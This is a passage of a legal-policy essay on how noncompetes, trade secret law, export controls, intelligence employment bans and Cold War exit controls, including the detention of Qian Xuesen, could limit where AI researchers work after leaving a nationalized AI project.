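The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to replace this patchwork with a national ban on noncompetes. It finished the rule in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas blocked it before it took effect, finding that the FTC had probably exceeded its authority. The commission under President Trump stopped defending the rule in September 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). The FTC's *Revision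 of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the text from the federal code on February 12, 2026. State law therefore still governs most of these agreements.

Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce reasonable noncompetes. The company has used them to keep some staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers must take a year of paid "garden leave", during which they may not take another job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee who complained that a year is "forever in AI" because few companies want to hire someone who cannot start for that long.

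Researchers still leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other well-known researchers left in August 2026. But Dean worked in California, where a noncompete could not have bound him, so we can learn little from his departure about how well garden leave works in London.

### What a researcher can't leave behind

Even without a noncompete, a company can sue to protect its trade secrets, meaning valuable information it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. These can include code and training data, and also knowledge that a researcher still remembers after she leaves, such as the fact that an expensive experiment failed.

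Some courts have responded with the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar someone from a new job if she would inevitably use her former employer's secrets in it. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager, left in November 1994 for Quaker, which made the competing drink Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's prices and marketing plans for the coming year. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and PepsiCo did not show that he had taken any documents.

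The federal appeals court in Chicago nonetheless barred Redmond from the Quaker job until May 1995. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had left, "playbook in hand", to join the other team before a big game. The judges also did not trust Redmond to keep PepsiCo's secrets, because he had misled the company about his plans. They might have been more lenient with someone who had been candid.

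In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine. A lock company wanted to stop a sales executive from working for a competitor because of what he knew. The judges objected that this would give the company a noncompete agreement after the fact, although the executive had never agreed to one and California would not have enforced it if he had.

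Congress took a position between these two when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016. The act lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets and obtain injunctions against threatened theft. But an injunction in such a suit may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions a judge puts on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse "and not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work, such as California's.

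In principle, then, a judge could bar a researcher from working on the same part of the training process at a new laboratory if she had copied files about it, but not just because she remembers how her old laboratory did it. This distinction is hard to enforce. If her new team avoids a dead end that held up her old team for three months, she may have used a secret or just shown good judgment, and she may not know which herself.

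### The suits over departing AI engineers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It accused him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, which he denies. His lawyer conceded at a hearing on September 2 that the judge would issue a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

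Judge Rita Lin, who would later rule for Anthropic against the Pentagon, issued the order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another xAI competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. The order would expire on October 7 unless extended.

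For those weeks, the order restricted Li more than a typical noncompete would have, in a state that bans noncompetes. It was easier to defend than a noncompete because it depended on files that he allegedly had and could give up. But it let xAI, his opponent in the case, decide when to confirm that the files had been deleted, which gave the company some power to delay his return to work. The suit was still pending in June 2026.

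xAI did worse against OpenAI itself, which it sued in September 2025. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time and not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 Lin dismissed that version for good. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work and would otherwise risk a lawsuit every time they did, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

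Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. He began around 2022, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government.

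In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network.

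The employers and prosecutors in these cases did best when they had files as evidence. xAI lost when its main evidence was that people had changed jobs and talked about their work. If jhallard is right that tacit knowledge is a laboratory's most valuable asset, trade secret law is weakest at protecting the knowledge a project would most want to protect.

### When the employer is the federal government

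How far these limits apply to a nationalized project depends on its legal form. If a private company ran the project under contract, California law would still void its noncompetes unless a federal law overrode it. If the researchers were federal employees, California could not set the terms of their employment, because a state may not regulate the federal government directly. The project could ask them to sign a noncompete, and its validity would depend on federal law. Judges would have few precedents, because agencies have mostly relied on secrecy agreements and on ethics rules about lobbying former colleagues rather than noncompetes.

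The trade secrets statute also lets the attorney general sue for "appropriate injunctive relief" against violations. Its ban on orders that prevent employment appears only in the part about private suits, so a government lawyer could argue that the ban does not apply to the government's suits. The government would still need evidence of theft or attempted theft, because knowing a secret is not a violation.

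Judges would probably defer more to the government than they did to ThedaCare. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training, partly because it gave great weight to officers' judgment about military needs. A general's affidavit about a rival country's progress in AI could carry similar weight with a judge deciding whether a researcher may start a new job.

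Congress could go further and override California's ban by statute. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers the national market for AI researchers. The FTC's rule was meant to override state noncompete laws except stricter ones, according to Mondaq. It failed because the judge thought Congress had not given the agency enough authority, an objection that would not apply to a statute. Congress would have to state the override explicitly, because its own trade secrets law protects state rules like California's.

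Congress could even impose a ban without any agreement. The ban would have to apply to a defined class of people, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish named or easily identified people without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversion. A law against hiring five particular researchers would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

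### Two years away from frontier AI

Suppose a researcher who earns $1 million a year at a nationalized project resigns, and her contract bars her from all frontier AI work anywhere in the world for two years. She could teach for $200,000 a year. If the project paid her nothing during the ban, she would lose $800,000 a year, or $1.6 million in total. If it paid her full salary, she would lose no income, but the project would spend $2 million and get no work from her. Doing this for 50 departing researchers would cost $100 million.

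| Who imposes the ban | Without pay | With full pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private contractor in California | Void | Still void; pay makes no difference |
| Private contractor in New York | Probably too broad | Better chance, though two years is long |
| Private contractor in Florida | Likely enforceable under the 2025 law | Likely enforceable |
| Congress, by a clear statute | Probably valid, but open to a serious due process challenge | Probably valid |

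Pay during the ban matters because judges consider hardship. New York courts have been more willing to enforce a noncompete when the employer keeps paying the worker. If a federal statute imposed the ban, a researcher could argue that it takes away her profession without a good enough reason. Full pay would weaken that argument, but she could still make it because two years is long enough for her skills to go stale, and she may care more about the research than the salary.

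The ban's scope also matters. If it covered only the methods she worked on, the government could justify it as protection for its secrets. A ban on all frontier work would also keep competitors from using her general skill, which trade secret law does not protect. It would even stop her from joining an American safety institute that studies other companies' models.

If the unpaid ban let her return to the project at any time, she could also argue under the Thirteenth Amendment that the state was using the ban to extract her labor. She would probably lose, since *Kozminski* requires more than a painful choice.

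With full pay, she earns the same at home as she would at the project. This removes most of the pressure on her to return, and so most of the legal risk, but it also leaves her no financial reason to return. The government would spend $2 million to keep her out of other laboratories for two years and get no research from her. It could spend less by barring her only from foreign laboratories and letting American ones pay her salary.

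## Bans on working for foreign governments and rivals

Federal law already bars some Americans from certain foreign jobs without compensating them. The rules come from arms control, nuclear policy and counterintelligence. They leave workers free to quit and restrict only whom they may help afterward. Officials wrote most of the rules with weapons or spying in mind, so coverage of AI research is uneven.

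### Project Raven

In 2014 Lori Stroud, who had worked for the National Security Agency, joined Project Raven, a hacking team in Abu Dhabi. More than a dozen former American intelligence staff worked there for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The team spied on suspected militants, but also on journalists and human rights activists. Stroud left after she found Americans among the targets, and Reuters revealed the program in January 2019.

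A Maryland company, CyberPoint, ran the work at first under a State Department license that did not allow it to target Americans. In early 2016 the UAE moved the project to a local company, DarkMatter. CyberPoint had warned its staff that they could not lawfully do the same work there without a new license. Some went home, but Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke became senior managers at DarkMatter, where their team built tools that could break into a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything.

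In September 2021 the Justice Department charged the three men with conspiring to violate arms export rules and computer crime laws. It agreed to drop the charges after three years if they kept to a settlement, which required Baier to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. They also gave up their security clearances, agreed never to hold a US clearance again, and accepted limits on future work, including a ban on jobs that involve hacking into networks.

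Because the men settled, no court decided whether their hacking was a "defense service" that required a license. The settlement came more than five years after they joined DarkMatter, so it punished them without keeping their skills from the UAE. The State Department had licensed CyberPoint's version of the project, so the licensing rule let officials choose which governments Americans could hack for but did not forbid such work.

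### Thirty months or a lifetime

An earlier law only required intelligence staff with access to especially sensitive secrets to report foreign government jobs for two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. In 2022, after the Raven revelations, Congress replaced that requirement with bans, which appear in section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

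The bans cover people in posts that the head of an intelligence agency has designated as exceptionally sensitive, including contractors and members of the armed forces. After leaving, they may never do security-related work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. They must wait 30 months before doing such work for any other foreign government. Both bans extend to companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. A willful violation carries up to five years in prison. Former staff must also report permitted jobs of this kind every year, indefinitely.

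The agency's head can waive either ban for up to five years at a time after finding that the job will not harm national security. A waiver pauses the 30-month wait but does not shorten it. A 2023 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, does not allow staff to appeal if officials refuse a waiver. But it gives them at least 30 days after written notice to leave a designated post and avoid the bans.

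That chance to opt out makes the law easier to defend, because the people it binds agreed to the restriction when they accepted access to secrets. A nationalized project could offer its researchers the same choice. Researchers already working at a laboratory when the government took it over would have less choice, since they could avoid the ban only by leaving their jobs.

The law currently covers an AI researcher only if she worked in a designated post at an intelligence agency or one of its contractors. It also restricts only later work related to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security, so even a former NSA analyst could build shopping software for a Chinese state company without violating it.

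### Pilots and other "defense services"

Prosecutors charged the Raven managers under the Arms Export Control Act. Under that act, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a license for defense services, which include training foreign forces and helping foreigners design, build or use weapons. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department's policy is to refuse licenses for China.

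Prosecutors have used these rules against two former military pilots. Daniel Duggan, who served in the Marines for 12 years, allegedly taught Chinese pilots to take off from and land on aircraft carriers while he worked for a South African flying school. A grand jury indicted him in 2017, and Australian police arrested him in 2022. On April 16, 2026, an Australian judge dismissed his appeal against extradition, AP (2026) reported. Duggan denies the allegations. He had moved to Australia and given up his US citizenship, according to ABC News' *Australia approves extradition of ex-US Marine for allegedly training Chinese pilots*. Giving up his citizenship does not excuse any training he gave while he was still a citizen.

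Gerald Brown left active duty in the Air Force in 1996 and later taught American pilots on F-35 simulators as a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026), he went to China in December 2023 to train air force pilots and spent three hours of his first day answering questions about the US Air Force. The FBI arrested him in Indiana on February 25, 2026, soon after he returned. He faces a criminal complaint, which prosecutors still have to prove.

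Prosecutors do not have to show that a pilot took any documents, because unlicensed teaching is itself the offense. That makes the arms rules much better suited to tacit knowledge than trade secret law is. The rules also have no time limit. Brown went to China 27 years after leaving the Air Force.

They do apply to military work, however. A researcher would need a license to teach Chinese officers to select targets with AI, but normally wouldn't need one to help a commercial laboratory improve a general-purpose chatbot, even if the army later used it too.

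### The nuclear model

Nuclear law covers civilian work. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without the energy secretary's authorization. The regulations, 10 CFR Part 810, apply this ban to civilian reactor technology and to help through training, consulting or "working knowledge". They authorize in advance most assistance to listed countries, including Britain, but Americans who want to help China's nuclear industry need specific permission.

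Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalized US citizen, recruited and paid American experts, without authorization, to help a Chinese state-owned company with reactor components. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence, although prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on classified information.

A similar AI law could ban unlicensed help to foreign frontier laboratories and exempt allied countries. Officials would not have to prove that a particular model had a military use. Nuclear assistance is fairly easy to define because nuclear programs need unusual materials and large plants, but an AI researcher can help a foreign team over a video call, and much of what she says may already appear in published papers. Part 810 exempts public information, and an AI law probably would too, so the hard cases would involve unpublished judgment about what to try next.

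### "U.S. persons" and Chinese chip factories

The Commerce Department restricts some work that the arms and nuclear rules don't cover. Since 1991 it has restricted Americans' help with foreign weapons of mass destruction even when no American goods are involved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). In 2021 the bureau, which runs the department's export controls, extended the restrictions to cover help for certain countries' military intelligence services.

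The current rule, 15 CFR 744.6, covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone physically in the United States (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as of August 2026). They need a license for any "contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist one of the listed uses. A foreign researcher on a work visa is covered while she is in the United States, but generally not after she returns to her home country.

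In October 2022 the bureau extended the rule to advanced chipmaking in China. Foreign equipment makers quickly told their American staff to stop serving Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 US citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some executives resigned, but Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, stayed and later gave up his US citizenship. A restriction based on nationality may therefore lead some experts to give up their citizenship rather than stop working for Chinese companies.

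The chip clauses are narrower than that reaction suggests and do not ban Americans from every job at a Chinese chip company. They cover people who approve or deliver shipments, or who service equipment, but not clerical work. They also exempt people who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of the employer.

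The bureau can also notify a particular person that her planned work needs a license because it could involve one of the restricted uses. It can do this orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. The constitutional ban on bills of attainder does not apply to such notices, because it limits legislatures. A researcher who received a notice could still raise due process objections.

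### Deemed exports

Under another export rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to her home country. This is called a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt.

The arms rules treat such disclosures similarly. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking them by letting two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with data from an Air Force drone project. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011.

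Deemed-export rules can bar a foreign researcher from a project, but they cannot require her to stay on one. They also apply less to AI models than seemed likely in January 2025, when the Commerce Department created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models. The department announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A laboratory may still need a license to show a Chinese engineer controlled chip designs, but it usually does not need one to discuss ordinary training methods with her.

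### What now reaches AI work

The most direct restriction on AI researchers comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025). The statement warns that Americans may need a license for employment that assists AI training for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The warning applies only when the person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Without that limit, it would cover almost any research job at a Chinese laboratory.

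"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns people against deliberately avoiding the facts. A researcher could not plead ignorance if her employer advertises its work for Chinese military intelligence. A researcher who builds a consumer product probably could, though she might worry about what else the company does with it.

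Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units, and an Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach it. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule does not forbid Americans to work for the Chinese companies, but it may make their job offers less attractive, because researchers at a laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments.

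A December 2022 law authorized the Commerce Department to control Americans' work for foreign military, security and intelligence services generally. In July 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed using that power for military and intelligence customers in all arms-embargoed countries, but the August 2026 text of the rule still had the older, narrower list. If the department adopted the proposal, it could restrict a researcher's work for the Chinese armed forces without having to connect that work to military intelligence.

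Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill of January 2025, would remove such distinctions. It would forbid Americans to do any AI research or development in China, for a Chinese company or university, or in collaboration with either. An individual could be fined up to $1 million and lose federal grants and contracts. The government could also seek an injunction and triple damages. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the senator's office, describes the research ban as a restriction on American companies, but the bill's text plainly covers individuals too.

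In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued that the bill could damage the American lead in AI that it was meant to protect. The bill has not moved beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists no amendments to it. Congress has since been more willing to restrict investment than employment. The defense law it passed in December 2025 authorized limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies but did not authorize a general ban on working for them.

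### Helping a foreign laboratory as speech

The Thirteenth Amendment offers little protection against these bans, because a researcher barred from working for some employers can still work for others or not at all. She could instead invoke the First Amendment, since much of her work is explaining ideas and writing code. The leading case against her is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the State Department had designated a terrorist organization, to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. Federal law banned giving such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court accepted that the group wanted to engage in speech, but voted 6 to 3 to uphold the ban as applied to this plan.

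Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished independent advocacy, which remained legal, from help coordinated with a terrorist group or directed by it. He reasoned that even peaceful help could free the group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. He also deferred to the government's judgment on foreign affairs. Employment is among the most coordinated forms of help. A government lawyer would also argue that a better commercial model improves the models available to China's army.

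The precedent has limits. Roberts stressed that the law applied to a small number of designated terrorist organizations, and he did not decide whether Congress could ban other kinds of speech to them. A Chinese university is not a terrorist organization, and the United States trades with China. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, wanted evidence that teaching lawful methods would help terrorists. A judge might ask for similar evidence before applying the Hawley bill to an American who writes a paper on medical imaging with a colleague in Shanghai.

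Daniel Bernstein had more success against export controls. When he was a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1990s, the State Department told him he needed an arms export license to publish an encryption program. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, 2 to 1, that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that lets officials block speech before anyone hears it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

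Bernstein wanted to publish his work for anyone to read, whereas an employee shares hers privately with one company. A researcher who posted a training method online could rely on Bernstein's argument, and usually on the export rules' exemption for published information, even if engineers in Beijing read it first. The exemption would not cover advice she gave them privately. A court could reasonably protect her right to publish the method but uphold a ban on her working for a foreign company.

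The licensing procedure is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has generally required officials who license speech to decide quickly, and judges to review those decisions promptly. But Congress exempted most Commerce Department export decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review. That exemption matters little for a shipment of machine tools, but a researcher would have a strong complaint if the department took a year to decide whether she could give a lecture.

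### Vague terms and the right to a profession

The Due Process Clause requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness claim partly because the statute applied only to people who knew whom they were helping and defined training as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". The Commerce Department's rule also requires knowledge, but its category of work that "may assist" military intelligence is broad.

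The Hawley bill is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Its definition of AI ends with any system or process that "uses computation" to determine outcomes or aid decisions, which would include a spreadsheet. But a researcher at a frontier laboratory could hardly claim she didn't know her work was AI, and judges seldom let people argue that a law is vague for others when it clearly covers their own conduct. An economist who builds forecasting software with a Chinese university would have a better case.

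Courts also recognize a liberty to follow one's profession, but they protect it only weakly. In *Conn v. Gabbert* (1999), the Supreme Court said this liberty is subject to reasonable regulation and noted that its earlier cases had involved a complete prohibition on a calling. A ban on working for Chinese employers would still let researchers work elsewhere in the field. Judges would probably uphold it if the government offered a plausible security reason, and they might hesitate only if it covered nearly every laboratory outside the project.

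### An offer from Beijing

Suppose a US citizen wants to leave a private American laboratory to train language models for a private company in Beijing. She has never worked in intelligence or held a clearance. No federal law currently forbids all such jobs, so whether she can legally take this one depends on the company and her work there.

She should first check whether Treasury Department sanctions ban Americans from providing services to the company. Next, she should find out who will use the models. If she knows that military intelligence will, she needs a license, which officials should presume to refuse under the eCFR text. Training soldiers or building weapons software would also fall under the State Department's rules.

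A Chinese AI company may also be on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. The department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, in January 2025. The listing does not forbid an American to work there, but anyone who gives the company American technology generally needs a license first. This includes unpublished technical information that other Chinese customers could receive without one. An American researcher could use her general skills and published research at the company, but explaining her old employer's unpublished training methods could be an illegal export even if she carried no files. Distinguishing her skills from the restricted technology would be as hard as distinguishing skills from trade secrets in a trade secret case.

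If the Hawley bill became law, she could not legally take the job at all. A $1 million fine might not deter someone with a much larger pay package, though triple damages could. The law would be hard to enforce while she stayed in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. She would mainly risk arrest on a visit home, as happened to Brown, or in a country that does extradite, as happened to Duggan.

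### An offer from London

The same researcher could join Google DeepMind in London with few federal obstacles. Britain is on the Energy Department's list of countries to which Americans may provide most nuclear assistance, and the chip rule exempts people who work for companies based in Britain or the United States. Her old employer could still sue if she took its trade secrets. If the London laboratory belonged to a Beijing company, or trained a model for one, she would have to ask the same questions about military intelligence as in China.

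In London, the limits on where she could work would depend more on her past jobs than on her nationality. If she had held a designated intelligence post, she could still work on DeepMind's commercial products as soon as she left government, because no foreign government controls or largely finances the company. But she would need a waiver to test models for security threats at Britain's AI Security Institute during her first 30 months out of government, because the institute is part of a foreign government, even though Britain is a close ally.

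## Passports, exit controls and the detention of Qian Xuesen

Export rules limit whom a researcher may help, but they do not stop her from leaving the country. To do that, a government needs an exit control, a rule that lets it stop people from leaving. The United States used exit controls against Chinese scientists in the 1950s, and it still has most of that power over foreign nationals. Citizens have more protection, but the government can refuse or revoke their passports.

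### Five years in Los Angeles County

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents of the time) came to the United States as a student in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked on classified projects and became a permanent resident in 1947. By 1950 he was a professor of jet propulsion at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). On June 6 of that year, the Army revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of Communist ties, and he soon made plans to go to China.

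Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, described what followed in an oral history, *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)* (1982). He remembered Qian asking for a few months' leave to visit his elderly parents, but Qian had announced that he would resign, so he may not have meant to return. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official, said the country should not let Qian go, because he knew too much. In August the Immigration and Naturalization Service ordered Qian not to leave. Officials seized his papers, which turned out to contain nothing classified, and then detained him for about two weeks.

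The Immigration Service also opened a deportation case, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party and had concealed it when he re-entered the country in 1947. Its evidence included a typewritten list of people at a meeting in the 1930s, with "Tsien" written at the side. Qian said he had thought the gatherings he attended were social. In April 1951 the service found him deportable, but the ban on his leaving the country stayed in force. He needed permission to travel outside Los Angeles County, and a colleague had to promise to report him if he left the county without it.

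None of this got Qian to work for the government. Without a clearance he could not do classified rocket research, so he taught and wrote a textbook on control systems. After he reached China in 1955, he led its missile program. Kimball, who according to DuBridge had been furious about the arrest, later called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Kimball's verdict is plausible but hard to prove. If Qian had sailed in 1950, he would have reached China five years earlier, while it was fighting American troops. The government's more obvious mistake was revoking his clearance on thin evidence, since until then he had been working for the United States willingly.

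### The students who could not go home

When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, several thousand Chinese students were in the United States. About 1,000 left freely in 1949 and 1950. After China entered the Korean War, the US government began to stop some students with scientific training from leaving. *Peking story (American prisoners in China)* (U.S. Delegation to the Geneva Conference, 1954) reported that 434 students had applied to leave since 1951 and that officials had refused 120. Those 120 could take any job but had to report their address and occupation every three months. The delegation also stated that no Chinese person in the United States had been "imprisoned, detained, or mistreated", which was false because Qian had been detained.

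The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) described one of the people affected, a Harvard chemist named Huang. He and 25 other students petitioned President Eisenhower. They wrote that they had never seen classified information, that some had been away from their wives and children for years, and that they were losing "the best years of our lives". They had received no answer when the article appeared.

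Han-Lee Mao, who had just earned a master's degree in oceanography, went to court. In October 1951 he tried to book passage to China, and the steamship company sent him to the Immigration Service. Four days after questioning him, and without giving him a hearing, the Service ordered him to stay in the United States because China might use his "scientific training and knowledge" against American forces.

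The government barred Mao from leaving under the Passport Act of 1918, which let the president control the departure of foreigners during a war or declared emergency. It presumably used the same law against Qian. In *Han Lee Mao v. Brownell* (1953), Judge Wilbur Miller of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voided the order against Mao. He reasoned that the Fifth Amendment protects a foreigner who lives lawfully in the country, so an official cannot stop him from leaving without first hearing his side. Miller did not reconsider the statute itself, because a lower court had already upheld it and Mao had not appealed that ruling to the Supreme Court, as required. The government could therefore issue the same order again after a hearing.

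### Scientists as bargaining chips

By May 1954 the government had privately concluded that it hardly needed the policy. Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation*, wrote that "very few if any" of the students who still wanted to go to China would have to be held for security reasons. The orders may still have been justified in 1951, when the Korean War was being fought and the students' knowledge was more current. Rather than simply release the students, Dulles wanted to make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" out of their release, because China was holding American prisoners.

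The two governments began talks in Geneva in August 1955. According to the Wilson Center, China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, and the United States had restricted roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students. Other counts are lower, partly because they cover different dates. Washington had lifted nearly all the orders that spring. In *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, Herbert Hoover Jr. (1955) told the American negotiator that only Qian's had remained in force after March 24 and that the Immigration Service had revoked it on August 3. China had just freed 11 American airmen, which led to rumors of an exchange.

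Even so, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) instructed its negotiators on August 7 to cite a letter from Qian as proof that students still could not leave. In September the United States publicly recognized that Chinese people who wished to return were "entitled to do so", according to a copy of the announcement in CIA files. By then, many of those it had kept from leaving may no longer have wanted to go. The U.S. Delegation to the Geneva Conference had expected in May 1954 that many of the 120 had already taken permanent jobs and changed their minds. Saying so in public served the government's interests, but Dulles had also referred in private to the "small number" who still wished to return.

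### What survives of the departure rules

Congress moved the power over departures into the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. The provision, 8 U.S.C. § 1185, still makes it unlawful for any foreigner to leave "except under such reasonable rules, regulations, and orders" as the president may prescribe. In 1978 Congress stopped requiring a war or declared emergency, so the president can now use the power in peacetime. Congress also deleted the section's criminal penalties, but officers can still physically stop a departure and, in some cases, take a traveler's passport.

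The regulations that applied this power in the Cold War are also still in force. They appear in eCFR's *Controls of Aliens Departing from the United States; Electronic Visa Update System* (2026) and, in nearly the same words, in the State Department's *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States* (2026). They forbid the departure of any foreigner whose "technical or scientific training and knowledge" an enemy or potential enemy might use to defeat American or allied military operations. The ban also covers foreigners who know defense secrets and seem likely to disclose them, and cases "of a similar character". Permanent residents count as foreigners under these rules, although the deemed-export rules exempt them.

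Suppose a Chinese citizen with permanent residence resigns from a nationalized project and books a flight to Shanghai. An officer who believes that the rules cover her must give her a written order to stay. The order becomes final after 15 days unless she requests a hearing. At the hearing she may bring a lawyer at her own expense, present evidence and question witnesses, but the government can rely on secret evidence. A regional official then decides, and she cannot appeal within the agency, so she would have to sue to challenge the decision.

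In court she could argue that her skills are civilian and that China is not an enemy. The first argument would be difficult if she had worked on military models, and judges would be reluctant to overrule the president on the second. She would have a much better case if she were going to Google DeepMind in London, because Britain is an ally and the clause on scientific knowledge applies only if there is an enemy or potential enemy.

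The rules are out of date. They assign duties to the governor of the Canal Zone, which the United States gave up in 1979, and to an Immigration Service that Congress abolished in 2003. The Department of Homeland Security inherited most of that service's powers, so a court would probably not void an order for this reason alone. Finding the people to stop has become easier. Officials learned of Mao's plans because a steamship company referred him to them. Since December 2025, the department has been able to photograph any foreigner who leaves.

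Like a ban on foreign jobs, an exit ban would not be forced labor. But it would protect the project's knowledge less well than one did in 1951. A researcher held in California can talk to colleagues in Shanghai every day, and only export controls and secrecy laws would restrict what she tells them.

### When a citizen needs permission to leave

Section 1185 also makes it unlawful for a citizen to leave or enter the country without a valid US passport, unless the president makes an exception. For most of American history, citizens could travel without a passport, as Justice William Douglas explained in a 1958 opinion reproduced in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Kent vs Dulles* (2014). Once the law required one, officials could keep a citizen in the country by refusing to issue it.

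In early 1952 the State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling, a colleague of Qian's at Caltech, a passport for a scientific meeting in London, on the ground that his trip would not be in the country's best interests. The department had no accusation of espionage against him and no secret to protect. Pauling was active in left-wing causes but, according to DuBridge, swore to him privately that he had never been a Communist. After protests, the department gave Pauling a "limited passport" that July, according to a newspaper headline in Oregon State University's archives.

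The Supreme Court set limits on this practice in four cases:

- **Kent v. Dulles (1958).** The State Department refused a passport to the painter Rockwell Kent because he would not state under oath whether he was a Communist. The Court ruled for Kent, 5 to 4. Douglas wrote that the freedom to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had not authorized the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs.
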